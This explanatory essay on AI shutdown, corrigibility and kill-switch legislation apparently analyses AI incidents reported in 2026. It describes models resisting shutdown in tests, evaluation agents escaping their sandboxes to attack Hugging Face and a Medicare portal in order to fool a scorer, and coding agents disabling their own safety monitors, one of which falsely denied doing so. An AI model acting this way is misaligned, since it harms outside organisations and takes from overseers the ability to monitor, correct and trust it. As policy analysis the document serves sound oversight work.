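Waiting is worth twice as much, so the machine has a reason to leave the switch alone. Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad:

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only when e is below one third. If the person errs more often than that, ignoring the switch would lead to a better result by the person's own standards.

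The machine's confidence matters as much as the person's judgment. Keeping the same payoffs and changing only the chance that the action is good gives:

| Chance the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring pays if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 − 10.2e | 4% |

A machine whose 98 percent confidence is justified loses little by ignoring people. A machine that is equally confident but wrong is dangerous, because it would resist in exactly the cases where someone needed to stop it. The game also assumes that the machine has the same goal as the person. If it has a different goal, the person's objection gives it no reason to stop.

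### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied that harder case in *Corrigibility*. A corrigible system cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down, even though its goals would normally give it a reason to resist. They asked whether a designer could make a system corrigible if it always chooses the action that scores highest.

The obvious method is to give the system points for shutting down when someone presses the button, but this creates a problem however many points it gets. Suppose that finishing its task is worth 100 points. If shutting down is worth 0, the system gains by disabling the button. If shutting down is worth 150, the system gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. If both are worth 100, the system gains nothing by causing or preventing a press, but it also has no reason to keep the button working, so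 it would leave a loose wire unrepaired if the repair would lose it one point.

Soares and colleagues also wanted the system to make sure any new systems it built would shut down when the button was pressed, which matters a great deal if AI systems design their successors. None of the methods they examined met all their requirements.

Today's models don't work by adding up points a designer wrote down, so these results don't apply to them directly. Developers train models to accept correction, and the models usually do. But the theory suggests this might not last, because a model that learns to pursue tasks more persistently also gains more reason to avoid interruption, unless its training specifically counteracts that.

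### Whether models have resisted shutdown

*Shutdown resistance in large language models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), from the nonprofit Palisade Research, reports that in controlled tests several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to. The rate depended heavily on the model and the wording of the instructions, and reached 97 percent in the worst case.

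Researchers disagree about why the models resisted shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment and argued that the models were confused by conflicting instructions rather than trying to survive. When they made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared. In later tests, Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in every model.

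Newer reports describe behaviour similar to what Palisade found, though in less detail. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* mentions a Berkeley study in which seven leading models, including GPT 5.2, acted to avoid being shut down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute as saying that models in tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Researchers designed these tests to bring out bad behaviour, so the results show what models can do under pressure but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

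Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the discussion is premature. In an interview that Giella quotes, Gates said AI systems are "not yet at the point" where they seize computers and nobody can shut them down, and he proposed mandatory monitoring instead. Gates is probably right that developers can still stop the models on their own servers, but it makes sense to install a switch before anyone needs it. The experiments give a reason to design it carefully even if confusion explains all of them, because a model that disables a switch through a misunderstanding still keeps running.

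The best precaution is to put the switch where the model can't reach it. A data centre operator can end a program or cut the power without relying on the program to shut itself down. Keeping the switch out of reach gets harder as agents take over a developer's engineering work, since an agent that maintains the software for running models may also have access to the software for stopping them. A developer could keep the shutdown controls on separate machines that only named people can change.

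### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer can switch off only the copies it controls, so downloaded open-weight models and stolen weights are out of its reach.

Lieu acknowledges in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which he calls "a difficult problem" because people can change a downloaded model however they like. Those models might be added to an alert system later. He wants to go ahead anyway because advanced closed models are the ones already hacking into companies. The bill's text is slightly broader than Lieu suggests. It has no exemption for open weights, so a large cloud company that sold access to an expensive open-weight model might have to be able to stop its own service, but every other copy would keep running.

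In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado concludes that any required evaluation of an open-weight model should happen before release, because a government can do little afterward. Maldonado also argues that before restricting a closed model, the government should show that open or foreign models don't already offer the same dangerous ability. Otherwise users may move to a model that no American authority can monitor or switch off.

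This is a sound test for misuse, where the danger is what the model can do for a criminal. It is less relevant when a particular system is out of control. If an agent is damaging a power grid, stopping it helps even if similar models exist elsewhere. Aguirre proposes chips that need renewed permission to run, which could in principle stop downloaded copies too, but only on new hardware.

### Noticing in time

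The total delay before a shutdown is

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the system

A kill switch shortens only the time it takes to shut a system down, and a deadline for decisions would shorten the time it takes to decide to do so. Noticing the problem often takes the longest. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach at Hugging Face. An agent that takes one action a second would take about 1.2 million actions in that time, and it would hardly matter whether the shutdown then took a minute or an hour. The bill's 15-day reporting deadline begins only after the company notices.

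The monitoring Gates calls for is therefore a good complement to a kill switch but a poor replacement for one. Monitoring software could also trigger the switch automatically. American stock exchanges use a similar trigger for most of the trading day, pausing trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7 percent. Automatic triggers cause false alarms, however, and the engineers of the Uber car in Tempe disabled its emergency braking to avoid them. A system could respond to an alarm by cutting an agent's internet access for a few minutes while a person checks the logs. False alarms would then cause so little disruption that operators would have little reason to turn the alarm off.

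### Services that depend on the model

The more people rely on a model, the more harm it does to switch it off. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a US example from before the bill existed. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it cut off everyone.

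According to Maldonado, British lawmakers said that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it was shut off. The model stayed off until July 1. The think tank CEPA argues that an order meant to stop cyberattacks hurt the people who defend against them, because they had been using the same models.

*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by a group of lawyers and technologists, argues that a mandatory switch would create new risks for critical infrastructure without fixing the problem that worries its supporters. It recommends rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead. A switch that can stop thousands of services at once would attract hackers, but large developers can already turn off their models, as Anthropic did in June. The risk therefore exists with or without the bill, which could reduce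 it by setting standards for who may use the switch and how.

The sponsors rely on the graduated response to limit disruption. When it writes the rules, DHS must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and it could require companies to be able to move customers to a backup. That works only if the backup is ready and the customer's software can use it. Maldonado expects careful buyers to split their work between suppliers, which costs money but also protects them against ordinary outages. A law could go further and require hospitals and power companies to practise working without the model, much as hospitals test their emergency generators.

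### Who may give the order

The June shutdown also showed how a government could abuse the power. The two sides still dispute the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The government presented its evidence verbally, according to Maldonado, and never published a standard for imposing or lifting the ban. The Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein writes that, from Anthropic's point of view, the order looked at best like an overreaction and at worst like part of a vindictive campaign.

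Foreign customers noticed as well. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) mentions a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a US "kill switch". Maldonado calls the episode a gift to Chinese developers of open-weight models, which Washington can't turn off.

Lieu (2026) draws the opposite lesson in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, which argues that the government had to improvise with a trade rule that offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". The government has shown that it can already force a shutdown, so refusing to pass a law wouldn't take that power away. Lieu also says the bill wouldn't slow model development, and compares it to the recall of unsafe cars. The sponsors cite a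 poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut down their systems. As they describe it, the poll didn't ask whether a cabinet secretary should be allowed to use that ability.

The bill would improve on the June order in some ways. It lists the incidents that justify an order, requires a report to Congress and lets the company challenge the order in court. It also requires that an incident has already occurred, so discovering a weakness in a model's safeguards, the reason for the June order, probably wouldn't be enough. But the bill would not repeal the export rules, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could use those rules again.

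The safeguards also have gaps. The Secretary must consult two other officials but doesn't need their agreement, and the same Secretary decides the first appeal. An order has no expiry date, and the report to Congress has no deadline. Maldonado wants companies to receive written notice and a chance to respond before a shutdown, which is reasonable for a flaw that a company can fix in a week but too slow for an agent that is attacking a hospital. American courts have a workable compromise. In urgent cases, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Congress could let DHS shut down a model immediately under the same time limit, and require a judge to look at the evidence before extending the shutdown.

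## Checking the limits against the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems and switched off software meant to watch them. The companies involved have published enough detail to consider what four limits would have changed: a compute cap, a ban on the abilities listed in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a rule that a person must approve certain actions, and a kill switch. None of these limits applied to the companies at the time.

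### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent should have worked alone, on an isolated virtual computer without internet access. The models ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses on its public models. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

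The 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and agents stuck on these began looking for help. By July 8 they were leaving one another messages on an internal server and had reached the internet. Over the next five days they got into Hugging Face, where they hoped to find answers. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research found in the agents' records that about 1,200 agents used this message board between July 7 and 13, and that 700 of them joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

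Within four hours, many agents had already found a general cheat that would get them the flag, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject a flag obtained that way. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found the flag, so the break-in gained the agents nothing.

OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, while the research model was still in training, one of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27 and the staff on duty let the evaluation continue. In early July the agents overloaded the server. The security team rebuilt it, incidentally wiping the message board, and testing resumed. OpenAI began stopping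 the runs only after an alert on July 19, and it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents the next day. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company on July 17 as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

The harm was modest for an attack on this scale. The agents took some private data and credentials, and copied private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) updated its first disclosure to say that the agents had also used four accounts on other services. According to Virtualization Review, Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered the models or datasets it offers the public.

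### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. On July 30, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins, and the company added a fourth in September. All four happened in hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. The instructions didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. They told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

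| Model | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository | Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Stopped when it realised they were real |
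| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic's preliminary view is that this was no more severe than the others |

Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic discovered the first three incidents only by scanning about 141,000 old transcripts. That search missed a batch, so the January incident with Opus 4.6 was not discovered until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

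### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had given an internal agent, running without the usual public safeguards, the ordinary task of researching medical spending. On June 19 the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

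OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company told the Australian government on September 10 by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports on the anger in Canberra at the delay.

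### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

The October cases happened during ordinary coding work inside OpenAI. On October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system when it switched off automatic alerts to the security team. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), someone had earlier told the agent not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it took this as a reason to silence the alerts.

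OpenAI discovered the second case on October 6. A GPT-6 Astra agent was moving a program to a new setup and removed its monitor so that the program would match a reference copy. It then told the user that it had not removed the monitor. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

OpenAI published the two cases on October 20 and reported no harm to outsiders. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI suggested the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

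### What each limit would have changed

The companies reported the events, but the entries in this table are analysis: they are judgments about what each limit would probably have done.

| Incident | Compute cap | Ban on listed abilities | Approval rule | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | MIRI's cap would have prevented it by ruling out all the leading models. Aguirre's would have helped only if the models took over 10²⁷ FLOP. | Would have made the models illegal, but OpenAI was running the test to find out how well they could hack. | Weak as an instruction, since the agents were already breaking a stricter one. Useful if they couldn't get around it. | Could have stopped the agents in June, but staff chose to let the test run. |
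| Anthropic's four | The same, at the cost of Claude models that customers use. | The same, since these were also tests of hacking. | Probably would have helped, if the network had blocked all outside contact until a person approved it. | No help, because nobody noticed until the runs were over. |
| Medicare portal | The same as for Hugging Face. | Would have applied if OpenAI had already found the hacking ability. | Uncertain. A person might have approved a visit to a public statistics site. | No help, because discovery took weeks. |
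| October cases | The same as for Hugging Face. | Arguable. The false denial might count as deception. | Probably would have helped, because changes to monitoring are easy to list and check. | Little help, because the agents removed the alerts that would prompt someone to use it. |

The approval column is the hardest to judge because the agents were already under limits on their autonomy. OpenAI had forbidden its test agents to use the internet or talk to one another, which is stricter than requiring them to get approval first. Anthropic's partner had meant to cut off the internet, but in practice the only barrier was a sentence in Claude's instructions. An approval rule would have failed in the same way if it had depended on the agent's cooperation.

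One exchange at Hugging Face also shows why the approval must come from a person. An agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's systems, reasoning that its task didn't cover real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

Approval works best at a boundary that agents rarely have a good reason to cross. These agents weren't supposed to contact any outside system, so a single attempt was reason enough to stop and ask. A reviewer wouldn't have needed to see every action, and one person could not have done so. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days. At 29 seconds each, the pace of the overworked reviewer in the earlier example, checking them all would have taken one person about 142 hours.

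In the October cases, a company could require a named engineer to approve any change to monitoring. The engineer would have to read the change itself, because the second agent's account of its work was false.

A compute cap would have prevented these incidents without anyone having to notice a problem, but only if it had been set very low. OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved and which Greenblatt estimates accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.7 were both commercial products, so a cap low enough to exclude the models in these incidents would also have excluded models in general use. MIRI would accept that, but anyone who wants a cap that allows today's products can't claim it would have prevented these incidents.

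A ban on hacking ability matches the danger better, but it relies on developers running tests like those that went wrong. It may also come too late, since OpenAI's agents left their first improvised message on May 12, during a training run, before there was a finished model to test. A ban would therefore need safe testing during training as well as before release.

### Whether anyone would have used the switch

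OpenAI could stop its own evaluation, and eventually did. On June 27 it had an alert and people on duty, but they judged a shutdown unnecessary. The repair in early July shows that a pause achieves little if nobody understands the problem, since the agents had rebuilt their message board by July 8.

OpenAI has since changed the default. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the rate Hugging Face recorded, agents would take about 150 actions in that time. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an action may be complete before the monitor flags it.

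OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight, and METR and Redwood did not assess its safeguards. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) also published a letter complaining that OpenAI gave the investigators data from only one week. Anthropic's results also give reason for caution. Its new live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in its incidents, but monitors that reviewed transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated.

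Late discovery was common in 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose the two of those incidents it rated "critical".

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act may not cover the breach that its sponsors cite. Tom's Hardware concludes that, because the bill excludes testing, an identical event wouldn't appear to trigger the government's emergency powers. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a lawyer could argue that this test no longer qualified once the agents had reached the internet, but the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing." The bill also applies to technology that a company offers to others, and the research model was never for sale.

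The bill applies much more clearly to the October cases, because they happened outside testing and the U.S. House of Representatives text lists "subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism" as a form of lost control. If the agents' models met the bill's cost and revenue thresholds, OpenAI would have had to report both cases within 15 days of learning of them. Congress could cover the July breach by ending the testing exclusion as soon as a tested system affects anything outside the test.

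### Poor security, bad goals or too much ability

People who agree on the facts disagree about what went wrong. Some blame security failures. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. If security was the problem, developers need better isolation, approval gates and monitoring, and a capability limit would give up a great deal over something engineers can fix.

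But a hundredfold improvement may not be enough at this scale. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in a million attacks an outside system. A billion runs would produce 1,000 attacks, and the improvement would still leave ten. Failures of isolation also don't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

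Others think the incidents show that the models have the wrong goals. Writing about an earlier OpenAI disclosure, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called a model getting around its restrictions to finish a task "the most classic alignment failure of all". Anthropic has moved partway towards this view. In July it called its incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It later tested this explanation by re-running Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to Claude's biased reasoning and recklessness.

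These are narrower faults than a wish to escape or take power. Claude never pursued a goal beyond its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what it had done. METR and Redwood found that agents at OpenAI worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Some agents refused to join the attack. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation, so clear instructions have some effect.

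If the model's goals are at fault, a limit that relies on the model to obey deserves little trust, and the controls should be where the model can't change them. There is also a case for forbidding more powerful systems until their developers can show that training has fixed the problem. Part of the remedy is outside all four limits. Many of OpenAI's agents were working on tasks that may have had no solution, and the early Opus 4.6 had tried to abort. OpenAI is now training models to recognise a broken task and ask for help or stop.

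The third view is that AI systems' abilities have grown faster than developers' means of controlling them. OpenAI recalls a program from about a decade ago that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly. That program could do no harm outside its game. The ExploitGym agents had a similar fault but far more skill. OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" and says it will slow the growth of capabilities when its safeguards need time to catch up. It paused some training and put its largest planned run on hold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz, "I think it is a good time to slow down." Anthropic also supports slowing development, provided that developers coordinate and can verify one another's compliance.

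This view gives the strongest support to capability limits, although bad behaviour doesn't always grow with ability. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30 percent of the time. Training can evidently reduce the problem, but 30 percent is still far too high for a system that can break into real companies. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A slowdown would give defenders little extra time if it covered only one or two companies and not the developers of those other models.

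## Choosing one kind of limit or combining them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early version of this choice in *Superintelligence* (2014). He divides methods of controlling a very intelligent machine into capability control, which restricts what the machine can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. His capability control is broader than the capability limits in today's bills because it includes sealing a machine off from the world, which restricts its actions without reducing its abilities.

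| Bostrom's method | What it involves | Closest idea today |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Cutting the machine off except for a narrow channel | Isolated tests, limits on an agent's tools |
| Incentives | Arranging its surroundings so that cooperation pays | Legal rights for AI systems to trade |
| Stunting | Slow hardware or little information | Compute caps |
| Tripwires | Automatic checks that shut it down | Monitoring linked to a kill switch |
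| Motivation selection | Giving it goals that make it safe | Training models to accept correction |

Bostrom thought the first four methods could at best buy time until people learned to give a machine the right goals. A machine stunted enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful, and a boxed one may persuade its keepers to let it out. But he was mostly discussing a superintelligence that somebody had decided to run. The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on building one, so the choice becomes whether to restrain a powerful system or do without it.

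### Whether ability brings independence

The main argument against relying on autonomy limits alone is that a capable enough system may acquire independence nobody gave it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrated this with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Besides resisting shutdown, the robot has a reason to break into other machines, because more computing power would improve its game. Bostrom later listed five instrumental goals that are useful for almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) likewise expect an AI of roughly human ability to seek the best techniques for achieving its aims.

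Most final goals would give a system a reason to avoid being shut down. Suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome, while staying on keeps nine others within reach. If a system ranked the ten outcomes at random, there would be a 90 percent chance that its favourite required staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), for a class of simplified environments.

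The best reply is that developers don't pick goals at random. Training pushes a model towards some goals and away from others. The theorem also describes the best strategy for a goal, not what a trained network will do. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) finds the effect weaker than Bostrom supposed. Even if goals are random, Gallow derives a bias towards preserving one's goals, keeping options open and leaving less to chance, but no general bias towards gathering resources or improving oneself.

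OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face fit both accounts. They sought internet access, credentials and one another's help, which are useful for many goals. But they sought them to pass a test, and they got them because the barriers were weak. A well-built barrier outside the model can therefore contain a system that has reasons to cross it. The barrier fails when the system becomes better at finding flaws than engineers are at fixing them, and engineers can't tell from an autonomy limit when that will happen.

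Aguirre adds a practical reason for stopping earlier. Aguirre argues that building a system first and judging its safety afterwards is "a dangerous road", because a company that has spent heavily on the system will face enormous pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal it. OpenAI resisted that pressure when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it's less clear that a company would do so with a model far ahead of its rivals'.

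### Misuse, and the ease of checking

Misuse is the simplest argument for a capability limit, because a person who wants to make a pathogen needs good advice from an AI system and can do the rest without it. Aguirre, whose scheme is generally lenient towards systems that can't act alone, concedes that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

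Defenders of autonomy limits can reply that other controls are better suited to misuse. A developer can check who its customers are and block dangerous requests, and DNA synthesis companies can screen orders. These controls leave other users with a useful model, but they work poorly for open-weight models. They are also not enough on their own. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, call new proposals against misuse welcome but insufficient while companies race towards artificial general intelligence.

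The other advantage of a cap is that a quantity is easier to inspect than conduct. Aguirre points out that a regulator could take readings from the chips without seeing anyone's data or model. Conduct is spread over millions of actions, and the company being inspected usually keeps the records.

Aguirre acknowledges that gains in efficiency erode any fixed cap, and he expects people to object to the surveillance. He also admits that government control over chips looks a lot like nationalising computing power, though he prefers that to a merger between governments and AI companies.

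An inspector can also measure the wrong thing precisely. If the worry is that software will refuse loans without human involvement, a bank's approval records are better evidence than the size of its model, even though the records are easier to fake.

### What autonomy limits keep

The best argument for limiting only autonomy is that people could keep most of what they want from AI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has helped biologists greatly without acting in the world, so a rule requiring human approval for an AI's actions wouldn't affect it.

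Most compute caps would also have allowed AlphaFold, which took far less computing to train than even MIRI's draft treaty allows. Defenders of a cap can therefore fairly say that much medical research could continue under it too. But a cap would block general systems that read across many fields, propose hypotheses and plan experiments. An autonomy limit would allow those systems but slow them down. How much depends on the work. Requiring a signature before each clinical trial would add almost no delay, but requiring one before each of 10,000 simulations would defeat the purpose of automating them.

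Autonomy limits also aim directly at loss of control. A capability cap makes a system less likely to be able to overpower its operators, while an approval rule keeps it from acting without them. The objection is that this protection is weakest in the worst case. A payment limit works very well against an ordinary agent that misreads its instructions, but it may not work at all against a system that can deceive the approver or rewrite the payment software.

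Finally, a government can tighten an autonomy limit one use at a time. It could require two people to approve a prisoner's release and nobody to approve a playlist, then revise either rule after an accident. A worldwide cap, by contrast, is a single number that affects hospitals as well as hackers. But the government could also loosen its autonomy limits just as easily.

These arguments mostly show that the two kinds of limit make up for each other's weaknesses. The remaining problem is how to combine them without banning every useful system.

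### Aguirre's liability scheme

Aguirre would put the greatest legal risk on systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. Under ordinary fault-based liability, a victim usually has to show that the company was careless. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was, as it might after an accident with explosives. Aguirre would also make liability joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and a judge could halt training that endangered the public.

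A developer could return to fault-based liability by claiming a safe harbor. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the main ones:

- A weak system performs roughly below the level of a human expert at its intended tasks.
- A narrow system has a fixed and quite limited range of tasks, for which its developer specifically designed and trained it.
- A passive system has very little ability to act or carry out complex tasks without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification".

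Other safe harbors cover models that use little compute, at most a tenth of Aguirre's caps, and systems with a proof or risk analysis showing negligible expected harm. The compute harbor would require only credible compute estimates. For every other harbor, the developer would prepare a safety case, a documented argument with evidence, and an agency or accredited auditor would have to approve it.

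To see what strict liability would change, suppose that a system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and that victims could prove fault one time in five. Suppose also that a safety measure costing $30 million a year would halve the risk.

| | Expected payout per year | Saved by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | $20 million | $10 million |
| Strict liability | $100 million | $50 million |
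| Strict liability, company worth $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million |

The measure pays for itself only in the second row. In the third, the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, so it has no more reason to be careful than under the old rule. Compulsory insurance would help up to a point, but no court can award damages after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue. Aguirre accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm, but he wants it because lawmakers could adopt it quickly, before an agency has written detailed standards.

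The standards would then sort systems into tiers. Developers could freely train a system strong in one of the three properties. A system strong in two would need registration before training, then outside audits and an approved safety case before release. For a system strong in all three, the government would have to approve the safety plan before training, and the finished system would need a kill switch that nobody could remove. Any system over the compute caps would be illegal until governments agreed to lift the caps.

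### Three products under the scheme

Imagine three products: a program that designs drug molecules, a household assistant that shops and pays bills, and an adviser that answers questions on law, medicine and engineering as well as a specialist could.

| Product | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Harbor claimed | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule designer | Low | Low | High | Narrow and passive | Granted, perhaps with extra rules for dangerous biology or chemistry |
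| Household assistant | High | High | Below expert | Weak | Granted until the assistant improves |
| Expert adviser | Low as sold | High | High | Passive | Doubtful |

The molecule-design program is the kind of tool Aguirre wants to encourage. Its developer can easily argue that it is safe, unless it is equally good at designing poisons.

The household assistant qualifies because its abilities are mediocre. If its maker replaces the underlying model and the assistant can then handle a tax dispute as well as an accountant, it becomes strong in all three properties and its maker faces strict liability, even though its buttons and permissions haven't changed. The company could avoid that liability, and still serve Aguirre's purpose, by keeping the old model or by making the assistant ask before it acts and claiming that it qualifies as passive instead.

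The adviser is the hardest case because, although it can't do anything by itself, a customer could connect it to a browser and a payment account with a short program, which sounds like a modest modification. Aguirre's appendix lists GPT-4, a model from 2023, as lacking strong autonomy, but today's leading models can work through long tasks once someone gives them tools. An auditor should therefore probably refuse the harbor and treat the adviser as strong in all three properties. As models get better at planning, fewer general systems can count as passive. A developer who wanted the harbor would have to build a model that was poor at long tasks, or keep the weights private and offer the model only through a service that blocked outside tools.

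Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, has since proposed a simpler rule that drops the passive harbor. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would apply strict liability to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run. This liability would apply only if the model can work in at least two areas of human thought and is capable of causing a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths or over $1 billion of property damage. Single-task systems in a constrained setting are exempt. Autonomy isn't part of the test, and a developer couldn't defend itself by showing that the model had acted on its own.

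This version covers misuse better, since an AI adviser that helped a terrorist would no longer be exempt just because it was passive. Courts would also not have to decide what counts as a modest modification. But it gives developers no reward for building a general system that leaves decisions to people, which was much of the point of Aguirre's original scheme.

### Competition between countries

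A country that limits its own companies has to worry about countries that don't. In his September 2026 speech to the UN, President Trump said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and Roll Call quotes him adding that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. He also rejected international oversight as a "globalist scheme". *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that more than 20 countries, most of them European, had called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, but the United States and China did not support them. Less than an hour before Trump spoke, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for the "responsible pacing of AI", according to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026).

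Axios describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all slowed down but whoever slows alone loses. Whether that is the right description depends on how likely the winner is to stay in control. Suppose that China has stopped and the United States is deciding whether to carry on. Let winning with control be worth 100, a joint halt 60 and loss of control −1,000. If p is the chance of staying in control, carrying on is better only when

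100p − 1,000(1 − p) > 60

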